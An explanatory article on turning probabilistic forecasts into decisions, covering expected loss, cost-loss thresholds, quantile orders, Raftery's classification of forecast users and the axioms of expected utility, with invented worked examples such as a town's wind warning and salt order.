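# Deciding from probabilistic forecasts: expected loss and acceptable risk

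## From a probabilistic forecast to a decision

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the possible outcomes instead of one predicted value. It can be as simple as "a 30% chance of high wind tomorrow" or as detailed as a probability distribution over a country's population in 2050. Weather services, central banks and the United Nations publish such forecasts, and trading firms and retailers use them to decide what to buy and how much to stock. The forecast alone does not determine the decision, because someone still has to judge whether a 30% chance of high wind is enough to close a bridge.

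The standard rule in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to take the action with the smallest expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses weighted by their probabilities. Many people and institutions follow a simpler rule and keep the chance of a bad outcome below an agreed limit. Statisticians and economists mostly recommend minimizing expected loss, and much of the literature is about why so many users of forecasts don't.

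### Where the probabilities come from

Weather forecasters get most of their probabilities by running a model many times, a method called ensemble forecasting. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, runs its model 51 times for each forecast, up to 15 days ahead, according to its user guide, *Medium Range Ensemble*. One run, the control, uses the unaltered starting state and model physics. The other 50 differ slightly in both, because neither the observations nor the model is exact. If 15 of the 51 runs produce high wind over a town, the raw estimate of the chance is 15/51, or about 29%. Since July 2025 the centre has also run a second 51-run ensemble that uses an AI system instead of the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025).

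Forecasters outside meteorology often have no physical model to run fifty times. The demographer Keilman reviewed three ways of assigning probabilities to a population forecast: extrapolating past data with a statistical time-series model, measuring the errors in earlier forecasts, and asking experts for their judgement. Forecasters can combine these methods, as Keilman did for Norway's population up to 2050.

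Whatever the method, the probabilities should first be calibrated, so that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Probabilities based on raw counts of the members of a weather ensemble are often poorly calibrated. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, gave this as the reason that weather agencies had made little public use of their ensembles. Statisticians correct much of the error by comparing old forecasts with what happened and adjusting new ones accordingly.

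A forecast can be calibrated without being informative. Suppose high wind strikes a town on one day in ten during the stormy season, and a forecaster announces "10%" every morning. The forecasts are calibrated, but they give the town no information beyond the long-run average. Simeone (2026) uses a similar example in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* to distinguish calibration from accuracy. A useful forecast is also sharp, meaning that its probabilities move well away from the long-run average when the situation allows.

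### A town deciding on a wind warning

A decision has four parts: the actions open to the decision-maker, the outcomes that may follow, a loss for each combination of the two, and a probability for each outcome. Take a town that must decide tonight whether to issue a high-wind warning for tomorrow. All the figures are invented. A warning costs the town 20,000 euros, in closed market stalls and overtime for repair crews. High wind does 150,000 euros of damage if nobody has prepared and 50,000 if people have. The losses, in thousands of euros, are then:

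| | High wind | No high wind |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | 70 | 20 |
| Issue no warning | 150 | 0 |

A table like this is a loss function. The 70 is 50 for the remaining damage plus 20 for the warning itself. The 20 at top right is the loss from a false alarm (a warning with no event), and the 150 is the loss from a miss (an event with no warning). These numbers come from the town, not the forecaster, and another town would fill in the table differently. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) builds this point into its formal definition of a weather-dependent decision.

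The expected loss of an action is its average loss, with each outcome weighted by its forecast probability. For an action *a* and outcomes *s* with probabilities *p*(*s*),

$$\text{expected loss}(a) = \sum_s p(s)\, L(a,s),$$

where *L*(*a*, *s*) is the entry in the table. With a 30% chance of high wind, issuing the warning has an expected loss of 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35. Issuing none has an expected loss of 0.3 × 150 + 0.7 × 0 = 45. The town should warn.

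Now suppose the forecaster reports only the most likely outcome, "no high wind", which has a probability of 70%. A town that believes this forecast will compare a loss of 20 for warning with 0 for staying silent, and will stay silent. Over ten such days, with high wind on three of them, silence costs 3 × 150 = 450 thousand euros, while warning every day costs 3 × 70 + 7 × 20 = 350 thousand. The single-valued forecast was correct on seven of the ten days, but it led the town to choose the option with the higher expected loss every time, because a miss costs so much more than a false alarm.

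The forecaster could announce "high wind" whenever the chance passes some lower figure. For this town that figure should be 20%, where the two expected losses are equal. But a neighbouring town with the same exposure to wind, where a warning means cancelling a festival and costs 60, should not warn at 30%, because its expected losses are 75 with a warning and 45 without. A single yes-or-no forecast can't suit both towns, whereas a probability lets each town decide according to its own losses. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (2026) contains a general version of this result for farmers. In its model, no farmer does worse on average with probabilities than with a single-valued forecast, whatever the farmer's payoffs, and a farmer gains only if the forecast contains information the farmer did not already have.

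This calculation relies on the forecasts being calibrated. If high wind in fact follows only 10% of the forecasts of 30%, the town's true expected losses are 25 with a warning and 15 without, so it issues a warning when it should not. If the forecasts are calibrated, Simeone proves that choosing the action with the smaller expected loss each time gives the lowest average loss that any rule can reach using the forecast alone. High wind then occurs on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, so the average loss of each action over those days equals the expected loss that the town worked out in advance. The same is true for every other forecast probability.

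The guarantee applies on average, not to any particular day, and it may provide little benefit. The town whose forecaster says "10%" every morning will never issue a warning and will lose 15,000 euros a day on average, the same as with no forecast. With perfect foresight, it would lose 7,000 euros a day on average.

### Least expected loss and acceptable risk

The expected-loss rule is to choose the action with the smallest average loss, weighted by the forecast probabilities. The acceptable-risk rule is to choose an action that keeps the probability of a bad outcome at or below a fixed limit.

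Suppose the town council replaces the table with a limit of 5% on the chance that high wind strikes without warning. When the forecast chance of high wind is 30%, the town warns under either rule. At 10%, the limit still requires a warning, with an expected loss of 25, while under the table the town would stay silent, with an expected loss of 15. The council no longer has to estimate damage and overtime, but it does have to explain why the limit is 5% and not 2% or 15%.

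A decision-maker who minimises expected loss needs the probability of every outcome that affects the losses. One who wants a result that holds with, say, 95% probability needs only a prediction set, which is a list of outcomes that contains the true one at least 95% of the time. This decision-maker finds each action's worst result across the listed outcomes and chooses the action whose worst result is least bad. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved that this procedure does as well for that goal as one using the full probabilities, provided the forecaster designs the set with the decision in mind.

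When the chance of high wind is 10%, a 95% list has to include both outcomes. The worst losses are then 70 with a warning and 150 without, so the town warns. When the chance is 4%, the list can leave out high wind, the worst losses become 20 and 0, and the town does not warn. The council's 5% limit gives the same decisions. Only the order of the losses matters, so changing the 150 to 100 or 10 million would not change either decision. This makes the limit easy to apply, but it would also be a decision theorist's main objection to it.

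### Raftery's five kinds of user

Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, gave the best-known account of who uses which method in his 2014 paper, published in a journal in 2016. He drew on five of his own projects: quotas for Inuit hunting of bowhead whales, a public weather website for the Pacific Northwest, projections of the HIV epidemic for the UN's AIDS programme, the UN's population projections, and his department's offers to graduate students.

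From these he distinguished five kinds of user. Low-stakes users lose little if the forecast is wrong, or lose about the same whether it is too high or too low. For example, a single best temperature is enough for somebody choosing between a sweater and a short-sleeved shirt. General assessors want an overall idea of how good the forecast is likely to be, as a reader of the AIDS programme's annual report might. Change assessors want to know whether a new measurement is out of line with expectations. If HIV prevalence in a country rises but stays inside the projected band, officials may carry on as before, but a figure outside the band may be grounds to intervene.

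Risk avoiders want to keep the probability of an adverse outcome at an acceptable level. Raftery's main example is the International Whaling Commission, which based its whale quota on a low percentile of a forecast. Decision theorists minimise expected loss, using an explicit numerical loss function. Raftery had to look outside his own projects for examples of these, and found wind energy companies that bid to supply a set amount of power and pay known penalties if they fall short.

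General assessors and change assessors can do much of their work without a loss table, since they are judging a forecast or a measurement and may not yet be choosing an action. Low-stakes users can often ignore their loss tables. In the town's table, a needless warning has a loss of 20 and a missing one a loss of 80; if the two were equal, acting on the most likely outcome would be correct. Risk avoiders and decision theorists would handle some decisions differently. Raftery concluded that formal decision theory has an important role "in a limited range of applications", chiefly where users know their loss function, agree on it and can measure it in money.

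He gave several reasons. People are often unaware of their loss functions, and may refuse to state them when they have to weigh money against lives. Working out the losses and doing the calculation takes much more effort than reading a probability. People also tend to value a loss differently from a gain of the same size, contrary to what the theory assumes.

Five projects are thin evidence. Raftery took part in all of them and none used an explicit loss function, but they were not a sample of forecast users. He names finance and marketing as fields where probabilistic forecasts are already routine, yet none of the projects came from either field, although both count gains and losses in money. The claim also conflates how people decide under uncertainty with how they should decide. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had separated the two in a 2006 report on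 weather and climate forecasts. The town council may not want to see a loss table, but going without one may still cost it 10,000 euros for every 10% day. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the table includes everything the council cares about.

Raftery made a partial concession, citing a 2011 result by the statistician Tilmann Gneiting for forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall or demand. If the loss from an overestimate is a fixed multiple of the loss from an equal underestimate, the best single number to act on is a quantile of the forecast, the value that the outcome falls below with a given probability. The user then has to state only this ratio, not a whole loss function. Many people who could not fill in a table of losses may be able to say that running short is about four times as bad as having too much.

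Later work has mostly repeated Raftery's classification without testing his conclusion. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review, cites it as a reason to fit the amount of uncertainty information to the audience. In an interview published a decade after the preprint, *Developing and implementing the UN's probabilistic population projections* (Alexander and Raftery, 2024), Raftery said that the use of uncertainty "really depends on the context", and a footnote cites the published paper. Theoretical work, including Simeone's proofs and the definitions in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, still starts from a loss or utility function that is already specified, which Raftery doubted most people could supply.

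The UK's national weather service, the Met Office (2026), concluded from 25 years of research in *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* that public understanding should not be a barrier to probability forecasts. This does not settle the matter, because Raftery had already said much the same and his doubt was about the losses.

A small study from 2020 comes closest to a direct challenge on that point. In *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues asked 74 people at a Royal Meteorological Society event how likely warm, dry weather would have to be for them to plan a beach trip five days ahead, and how likely dangerous wind would have to be for them to pack up and leave a campsite. Most would go to the beach once the chance of good weather passed about 70%. They would leave the campsite at a much lower chance of dangerous wind, and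 the researchers advised forecasters to raise the alarm at 30% or below. When explaining their choices, participants talked about weighing a spoiled holiday against the regret of putting their children in danger.

Rodwell and colleagues judged the answers reasonably consistent with people maximising their expected feelings about the decision. If so, a person can act on a loss function without being able to write it down. The support is modest, since the researchers inferred the feelings from the thresholds instead of measuring them separately, and they allowed that their participants probably knew more about probability than most forecast users do. Each participant was also deciding alone or for a family, whereas a town council or a whaling commission has to find a threshold that people with different losses will accept.

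## How the expected-loss rule works

A decision threshold is the forecast probability above which the decision-maker acts. In the wind example it was 20%, the probability at which the two actions had the same expected loss. Comparing expected losses gives a threshold for any choice between two actions. With small changes, the same method also gives the right amount to order when demand is uncertain and shows when to wait for a better forecast.

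### The cost-loss ratio

The simplest case needs only two numbers. Protecting against an event costs *C*, whether or not the event happens, and prevents all the damage. An unprotected event causes a loss *L*. If the forecast probability of the event is *p*, the expected losses are

$$\text{protect: } pC + (1-p)C = C, \qquad \text{do not protect: } pL + (1-p)\cdot 0 = pL.$$

Protecting has the smaller expected loss when *C* < *pL*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives

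$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

The cost-loss ratio, *C*/*L*, is also the decision threshold here. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) uses the example of an organiser who can cancel an outdoor event ahead of bad weather. If cancelling costs 20,000 euros and a washed-out event costs 100,000, the organiser should cancel when the chance of bad weather is above 20%. If cancelling cost more than the washout, the ratio would be above 1 and the organiser should go ahead even when bad weather is certain. Only the ratio matters, so a market trader with 100 euros at stake can have the same threshold as a festival with a million.

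Meteorologists have known versions of this rule for about a century. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces a similar calculation to 1922 papers by Ångström and Bilham, who used forecasts without probabilities. Thompson added probabilities in 1950 and called the result "the principle of calculated risk". The same year, Gringorten derived an equivalent model to show that forecasters could leave decisions to their users if they gave them probabilities. Thompson developed the idea in a 1952 paper and in another with Glenn Brier in 1955. Glahn (2004) called these papers landmarks. From the 1960s, Allan Murphy did more than anyone to make the cost-loss ratio a standard tool for judging the value of forecasts.

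Wilks illustrates the benefit with an invented set of calibrated forecasts. The event happens 30% of the time, and the forecast probabilities run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. If protecting costs a user 5 and an unprotected event costs 100, the threshold is 5%. The user therefore protects on the 71% of days when the forecast is 10% or higher, which costs 3.55 a day averaged over all days. The user loses nothing on the other days because the event never follows a 0% forecast. Protecting every day would cost 5 a day.

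A forecaster might instead give no probabilities and announce the event only when its chance is at least 50%. A user who protects only on those days spends an average of 1.5 a day on protection but suffers the event unprotected on 8.8% of days. The average loss is then 10.3, about twice the cost of protecting every day. The same announcements would be ideal for somebody whose cost-loss ratio is 50%. Researchers usually express the savings from a forecast as a share of what a perfect forecast would save, called the relative economic value.

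### The general threshold for two actions

The town's wind warning does not quite fit the simplest case, because high wind does some damage even when people have prepared. The general version allows a different loss in each of the four cells of the table and uses two differences between them. The extra loss from a false alarm, *a*, is how much more is lost by acting than by not acting when nothing happens. The extra loss from a miss, *m*, is how much more is lost by not acting than by acting when the event happens.

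Acting saves *m* with probability *p* and wastes *a* with probability 1 − *p*. It has the smaller expected loss when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

For the town, *a* is 20 − 0 = 20 and *m* is 150 − 70 = 80, so the threshold is 20/100, or 20%. For the neighbouring town with the festival, *a* is 60. Its loss when high wind follows a warning is 50 + 60 = 110, so *m* is 150 − 110 = 40 and the threshold is 60/100, or 60%. The cost-loss ratio is the special case where *a* = *C* and *m* = *L* − *C*, so *a* + *m* = *L* and the threshold is *C*/*L*.

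The subtraction removes losses that the decision can't change. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) does the same for models that predict which patients have a disease. It subtracts the loss for correctly clearing a healthy patient from the loss for a false alarm, and the loss for a correct diagnosis from the loss for a miss. The remaining loss depends on how well the model separates patients with the disease from those without it.

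The threshold depends on what the loss figures represent. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) concerns analysts in a security operations centre, who decide which computer alerts to investigate. It assigns a loss of 10 to a missed attack, 1 to a needless investigation, and 0 to a correct decision, so the threshold for investigating is 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%. If the 1 were instead the cost of investigating any alert, genuine or not, and the 10 were the loss from an attack that nobody investigated, the threshold would be the cost-loss ratio, 1/10, or 10%. The difference is small here, but with values of 1 and 2 the two methods give 33% and 50%.

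Either way of counting can be correct. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* includes a model of a grower protecting plants from frost, in which only needless protection has a cost. A real grower pays for the heaters whether or not frost comes, but their cost on a frosty night can be left out if the loss from an unprotected frost is reduced by the same amount. In the town's table, this means subtracting 70 from both entries in the high-wind column, leaving 0 for a warning and 80 for a miss. The decision stays the same at every probability.

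The probability threshold for acting is higher when acting would prevent only part of the loss. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) considers whether to send a crew to clear ice from a power line before it fails. A ground crew costs $50,000 and the potential loss is $400,000. If the crew could prevent all of that loss, the operator should send it whenever the chance of icing is above 12.5%. If the crew could prevent only half, the threshold would be 25%, because the $50,000 cost would be compared with $200,000 of avoided loss.

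When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, the formula produces warnings that usually turn out to be unnecessary. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) weighs the loss from closing a bridge against the loss from a collapse, including rebuilding and deaths. A collapse causes so much more loss than the traffic disruption that the method issues warnings while the risk of failure is still low. If the loss from a missed collapse (*m*) were 99 times the loss from a needless closure (*a*), the authority should close the bridge at any risk above 1%. Up to 99 of every 100 closures made near that threshold would then be false alarms, but closing would still be the correct decision under the rule.

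A service with several warning levels needs a table with one row per level, but it can choose the row with the smallest expected loss in the same way.

### Choosing an amount

Many decisions are about how much, not whether. Suppose the town has to order road salt for the winter. Each tonne it runs short costs 90 euros extra, because it has to buy at emergency prices, and each tonne left over costs 30 euros in storage and waste. The figures are invented, as is the forecast of how much salt the town will need:

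| Tonnes needed | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |

The town can decide one tonne at a time. Another tonne saves 90 euros if the town needs it and costs 30 euros if not. This is the two-action choice again, with *a* = 30 and *m* = 90, so the town should keep adding tonnes as long as the chance of needing the next one is above 30/(30 + 90), or 25%. The chance of needing more than 300 tonnes is 40%, and the chance of needing more than 400 is 20%, so the town should go beyond 300 and stop at 400.

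Stopping when the chance of needing more has dropped to 25% means ordering enough to cover the need with a probability of 75%. The best order is therefore the 75% quantile of the forecast, which is 400 tonnes. In general, if each unit of shortage costs *s* and each unit of excess costs *e*, the best amount *q* satisfies

$$P(\text{need} \le q) = \frac{s}{s+e}.$$

When the possible amounts come in steps, as here, the best choice is the smallest amount whose probability of being enough reaches this fraction. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come. A user for whom each unit short is four times as bad as each unit left over should order the 80% quantile of the forecast.

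Calculating the expected loss of each order directly confirms the result:

| Order (tonnes) | Expected loss (euros) |
|---|---|
| 300 | 6,600 |
| 320 (the average need) | 6,240 |
| 400 (the 75% quantile) | 4,800 |
| 500 | 5,400 |

Ordering the average need of 320 tonnes costs the town 1,440 euros more than the best order, because the average doesn't account for shortages being three times as expensive as leftovers.

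*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) also covers other kinds of loss. If the loss grows with the square of the error, the best number is the mean of the forecast distribution. If it grows in proportion to the error, equally in both directions, the best number is the median. Under mild conditions, a quantile is the best choice only if the loss has a fixed cost per unit of error in each direction, as in the salt order, or takes this form after the quantity is rescaled.

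The quantile rule therefore fails when the ratio changes with the size of the error. The town might borrow the first missing tonne from a neighbour, but a shortage of 200 tonnes could close its roads. The town would then have to use the full table to calculate the expected loss of each order.

A simulation in the same paper shows how much confusion can result when no loss function is specified. Gneiting generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knew how the values arose and forecast their mean each day. The optimist forecast 5 every day, and the pessimist forecast 0.05. By average absolute error, where lower is better, the pessimist scored 0.96 and the statistician 0.97. The statistician did slightly worse despite having far more information because the mean is the best forecast for a different loss. A forecaster with the same information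 who reported the median scored 0.86. In two of the business surveys that Gneiting collected, about half of the respondents judged their forecasts by percentage error, which rewards forecasts that are much too low.

A quantile forecast can also guide a yes-or-no decision. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) gives the example of a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% who needs protection from rain. This user should act if the 90% quantile of the rainfall forecast is above zero, since the chance of rain is then at least 10%. A forecast service can therefore support the same decision with either quantiles or probabilities, as long as it includes the level the user needs.

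### Why the average forecast is not enough

A decision-maker who has only the average of a forecast can use the loss at that average as the expected loss if the loss is a straight-line function of the outcome. If every extra centimetre of snow costs a town another 1,000 euros to clear, the expected cost is 1,000 euros times the average snowfall, however uncertain the forecast is. Using the loss at the average can give the wrong answer when the loss has a kink or a jump, which is common where there is a dike, a safety limit or a contract.

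The hydrologist Ezio Todini illustrates this with a flood example in *Forecasting*. The forecast of a river's level is a normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve, with a mean of 10 metres and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The dike is 10.5 metres high. Damage is zero if the water stays below the top of the dike and grows by a million dollars for each metre above it. At the average forecast of 10 metres, the damage is zero. But the water has a 46% chance of going over the dike, and Todini puts the expected damage at $6.59 million.

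That figure depends on which metres are counted. When the river overflows the dike, its average level is about 14.3 metres, and multiplying this by the 46% chance of overflow gives 6.59. Todini's total therefore includes a million dollars for every metre of the river's level, even the 10.5 metres below the top of the dike. Counting only the metres above the dike, which average 3.8 when it overflows, gives an expected damage of about $1.75 million.

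The expected damage is far from zero in both calculations, but the difference could change an actual decision. Emergency barriers that cost $3 million and prevented all the damage would be worth putting up if the expected damage were $6.59 million, but not if it were $1.75 million. The two calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in the loss function.

Todini also describes how reservoir operators have used expected losses. Before a flood, they can release water to make room, but they may need that water later for irrigation or electricity. A method used at Lake Como, in northern Italy, since 1997 adds the expected losses from releasing water and from flooding to find the release with the smallest total. Flooding in the city of Como became over 30% less frequent, the shortage of water fell by 12% on average, and electricity production rose by 3%. Todini, who proposed the method,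 credits the use of the full probability distribution. His account does not include a comparison with the same forecasts reduced to single values, which would have separated the effect of the probabilities from that of the other changes.

### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

So far the decision-maker has had one chance to act. Often they can wait for tomorrow's forecast, which will probably be more accurate, but acting tomorrow will cost more. An organiser may pay a smaller fee for cancelling on Thursday than on Friday.

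Suppose there is a 30% chance of an event that causes a loss of 100. Protecting today costs 20. Protecting tomorrow costs 30, but tomorrow's forecast will be perfect. Today's cost-loss ratio is 20%, which is below 30%, so under the simple rule the user would protect today. But that rule only compares protecting today, which costs 20, with never protecting, which has an expected loss of 30. A user who waits will pay 30 tomorrow if the event is coming and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss of waiting is 0.3 × 30 = 9, less than half the cost of protecting today.

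The option to wait raises the probability needed to justify acting today. If tomorrow's forecast will be perfect, protecting now has a lower expected loss than waiting only if 20 is less than 30*p*, so *p* must be above 67%. For many users, the right response to a 30% forecast is therefore to prepare but not act yet.

Tomorrow's forecast will usually be better but not perfect. Jewson and colleagues handle this with two extra probabilities, both estimated today. One is the chance, *p*′, that tomorrow's forecast will be above tomorrow's decision threshold, so that the user will act. The other is the chance, *p̂*, that the event will happen anyway if the user does not act. If *C*₁ is the cost of acting tomorrow, then

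$$\text{expected loss of waiting} = p'\,C_1 + (1-p')\,\hat{p}\,L.$$

With a perfect forecast, *p*′ is 0.3 and *p̂* is zero, which gives 9 again. Suppose instead that tomorrow's forecast will be either 50% or 10%, with equal chances. The average is still 30%, as calibration requires. Tomorrow's threshold is 30/100 = 30%, so the user will protect if the forecast is 50% but not if it is 10%. The expected loss of waiting is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 20, the same as the cost of protecting today. If tomorrow's forecast were certain to be 30% again, the expected loss of waiting would be 30, so protecting today would be better.

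The user therefore needs to know both the forecast and how much it is likely to change. Forecast services do not normally publish the likely change, although they could estimate it from past forecasts.

Jewson and colleagues tested the method on 2,500 simulated pairs of temperature forecasts, made two days and one day before an event that extreme heat would stop. Cancelling cost 5% of the potential loss two days ahead and 10% one day ahead. Their method had a smaller average loss than always deciding on the earlier day, always deciding on the later day, or applying the simple cost-loss rule on each day in turn. When late cancellation cost half the potential loss, applying the simple rule on each day did just as well. The test favoured the method because the researchers generated the data to fit its assumptions and made the later forecast's typical error half that of the earlier one, a much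 larger improvement than real temperature forecasts show in a day.

### What the rule assumes

All these thresholds, like the town's, rely on calibrated forecasts. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) derives the cost-loss threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast but does not adopt it for operating use. Instead, it calculates what its icing forecasts would be worth across a range of thresholds and cost-loss ratios.

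*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine several probabilities into one, points out that an error in the probability causes a loss only if it changes the action. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30% and the forecast is 50%. A user with a threshold of 20% would protect at either probability, so the error causes no loss. A user with a threshold of 40% protects only because of the error and, if an unprotected event costs 100, pays 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30.

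Users who have a record of how past forecasts turned out can correct a new forecast before applying the threshold. Wilks describes a method, published by the meteorologist Ed Epstein in 1966, in which the user treats the stated probability as if it came from a certain number of past cases and then adds the actual record. Epstein thought about ten cases was the right number for the new US rain forecasts of the time. Suppose the town also uses ten cases for its forecaster's 30%, and high wind has followed only 10 of the last 100 such forecasts. The corrected probability is (10 × 0.3 + 10)/(10 + 100), or about 12%. This is below the town's 20% threshold, so it should not warn.

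With a long record, the initial weight hardly matters. Wilks cites a record of about 12,000 US rain forecasts from half of 1980. Forecasts of events like bridge failures are much harder to check, because the events are rare and the thresholds for acting are low. An authority that closes a bridge at a 1% risk would need hundreds of forecasts near 1% to find out whether the true rate was 1% or 3%.

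The user also has to know the losses, though not always precisely. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* says its threshold depends on the assumed costs, which vary by region, and advises against treating it as a universal recommendation. For the town, suppose the extra loss of a miss could be anything from 60 to 120 instead of exactly 80. The threshold would then be between 14% and 25%. When the forecast is below 14% or above 25%, the town can decide correctly without knowing the exact loss. The exact loss matters only when the forecast is between those values, but a town that gets many such forecasts will have to settle on a figure.

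The formulas also treat a loss of 10 million as ten times as bad as a loss of 1 million, whereas a risk-averse decision-maker would consider it more than ten times as bad.

Finally, the simple threshold assumes that today's decision does not affect tomorrow's losses. Wilks gives the example of a grower who may have to protect a crop from frost on two nights running but can lose it only once. The grower can find the best plan by working backwards from the second night. Suppose protection costs 20 a night, the crop is worth 100, and the chance of frost on the second night is 30%. If the crop survives the first night, the grower should protect it on the second. A crop that survives the first night is therefore worth only 80 after the cost of that protection, and the threshold for the first night is 20/80, or 25%, rather than the 20% that would apply to a single night. If the chance of frost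 on the first night is 22%, protecting on both nights costs 40, while taking the risk on the first night and protecting on the second if the crop survives has an expected loss of 0.22 × 100 + 0.78 × 20 = 37.6.

Longer sequences of decisions need a computer. In 1998, Wilks and Wolfe modelled irrigation of a lettuce crop over 62 days, tracking plant growth, soil moisture and the latest forecasts. The best threshold for irrigating changed with the date, the soil moisture and the forecast for the next day.

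Warnings to the public raise a similar problem, because people's response to a warning may depend on how previous warnings turned out. Suppose that after several false alarms, half of the town's residents stop preparing. A warning now prevents 50,000 euros of damage instead of 100,000, so the town's threshold rises from 20% to 40%. Each of those false alarms cost the town more than the 20,000 euros in the table, because it also made later warnings less effective. To account for this, the town would need to know how many residents stop preparing after each false alarm.

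## Why losses must share one scale

Most of the decisions so far involved only money. Many others also involve injuries, deaths or lost time, and the expected-loss rule can't compare these with money until somebody puts them all on one scale.

### Why the ratio needs a common unit

Suppose closing a bridge for a day would delay drivers by a total of 2,000 hours, and leaving it open on the day it fails would kill four people. Dividing the delay by the deaths gives 500 hours per life, which can't be compared with a forecast probability because a probability has no unit. If the authority counted the delay in minutes, the figure would be 30,000 for the same bridge. The authority has to express both losses in one unit. If it judges one death to be as bad as a million hours of delay, the ratio is 2,000/4,000,000 and the hours cancel. The authority should then close the bridge when the chance of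 failure is above 0.05%.

The common unit could be money, hours or something invented for the purpose, because the threshold depends only on how the losses compare.

A ranking of outcomes from best to worst doesn't contain enough information to compare options by their averages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two options, using higher numbers for better outcomes. The first has an even chance of 2 or 4, which averages 3, and the second has an even chance of 0 or 5, which averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which is now higher than the first.

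### The utility theorem

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when a suitable scale exists. They considered a person who ranks gambles with known probabilities, much like a user with a calibrated forecast. They proved that if the ranking meets four conditions, each outcome can have a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This theorem describes only the person's choices, so they may never think about utility or try to maximise it.

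| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Independence | If B is at least as good as A, then a 10% chance of B (or any other chance) is at least as good as the same chance of A, provided the rest of the gamble is identical |

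Conversely, anyone who maximises expected utility meets all four conditions. Once the person has picked numbers for two of the utilities, as Celsius picked numbers for the freezing and boiling points of water, their preferences fix all the others.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 finding these losses by asking about gambles. For example, a resident may have to choose between leaving home and staying when a disaster threatens. Staying when no disaster comes is the best outcome, with a loss of 0, staying through a disaster is the worst, with a loss of 1, and leaving is somewhere in between. If the resident would be indifferent between leaving and staying when the chance of disaster is 2%, then leaving has a loss of 0.02, because staying has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1.

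The 2% is also the resident's decision threshold, because on a utility scale the cost-loss ratio equals the probability at which they would act. The resident can therefore apply the rule by answering this one question, without putting a price on anything. Rodwell and colleagues asked campers and beachgoers questions of this kind.

### Which conditions people dispute

Independence is the most disputed condition. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, describes the other three as relatively uncontroversial. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* gives the standard objection, that independence rules out some preferences that seem perfectly rational.

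The best-known case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the encyclopedia's version, one of 100 tickets determines the prize. People first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain $2,400. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, with nothing on the other tickets. Many now choose the $2,500.

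In both choices, 66 of the tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes ($2,400 in the earlier choice and nothing in the later one), so independence requires the person to ignore them. The remaining 34 tickets are identical in the two choices, so somebody who takes the safe option in one and the risky option in the other can't be maximising expected utility. In effect, this person values cutting the chance of getting nothing from 1% to zero more than cutting it from 67% to 66%. Many users of forecasts probably feel the same about removing the last 1% chance of a flood.

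One reply is that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain $2,400 than after a long shot, because of the regret. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the conflict disappears. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same move could excuse any violation, so the theory would rule out nothing. Others, including the philosopher Lara Buchak, replace independence with a weaker condition that lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

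For decisions about lives, completeness may be the bigger problem. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, finds the condition compelling when the options are similar, such as pension plans, but less so when they include curing cancer and eradicating poverty. The mathematician Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable condition. An official who can't say how many days of disruption are as bad as one death lacks a preference that the theorem assumes, but has not made a logical error.

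### Expected money and expected utility

A person who minimises expected money losses treats every euro as equally important, but most people don't. The first 10,000 euros of a household's savings matter more to it than the last 10,000. Johnson (2004) notes in *Rediscovering Risk* that utility functions normally reflect this, and that risk aversion follows.

*Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory* (Baron, 2017) illustrates the difference with a person whose utility is the square root of the amount of money. An even chance of $16 or $4 is worth $10 on average, but its expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. A certain $9.50 has a utility of about 3.08, so this person prefers it to the gamble, even though it is less than the gamble's average.

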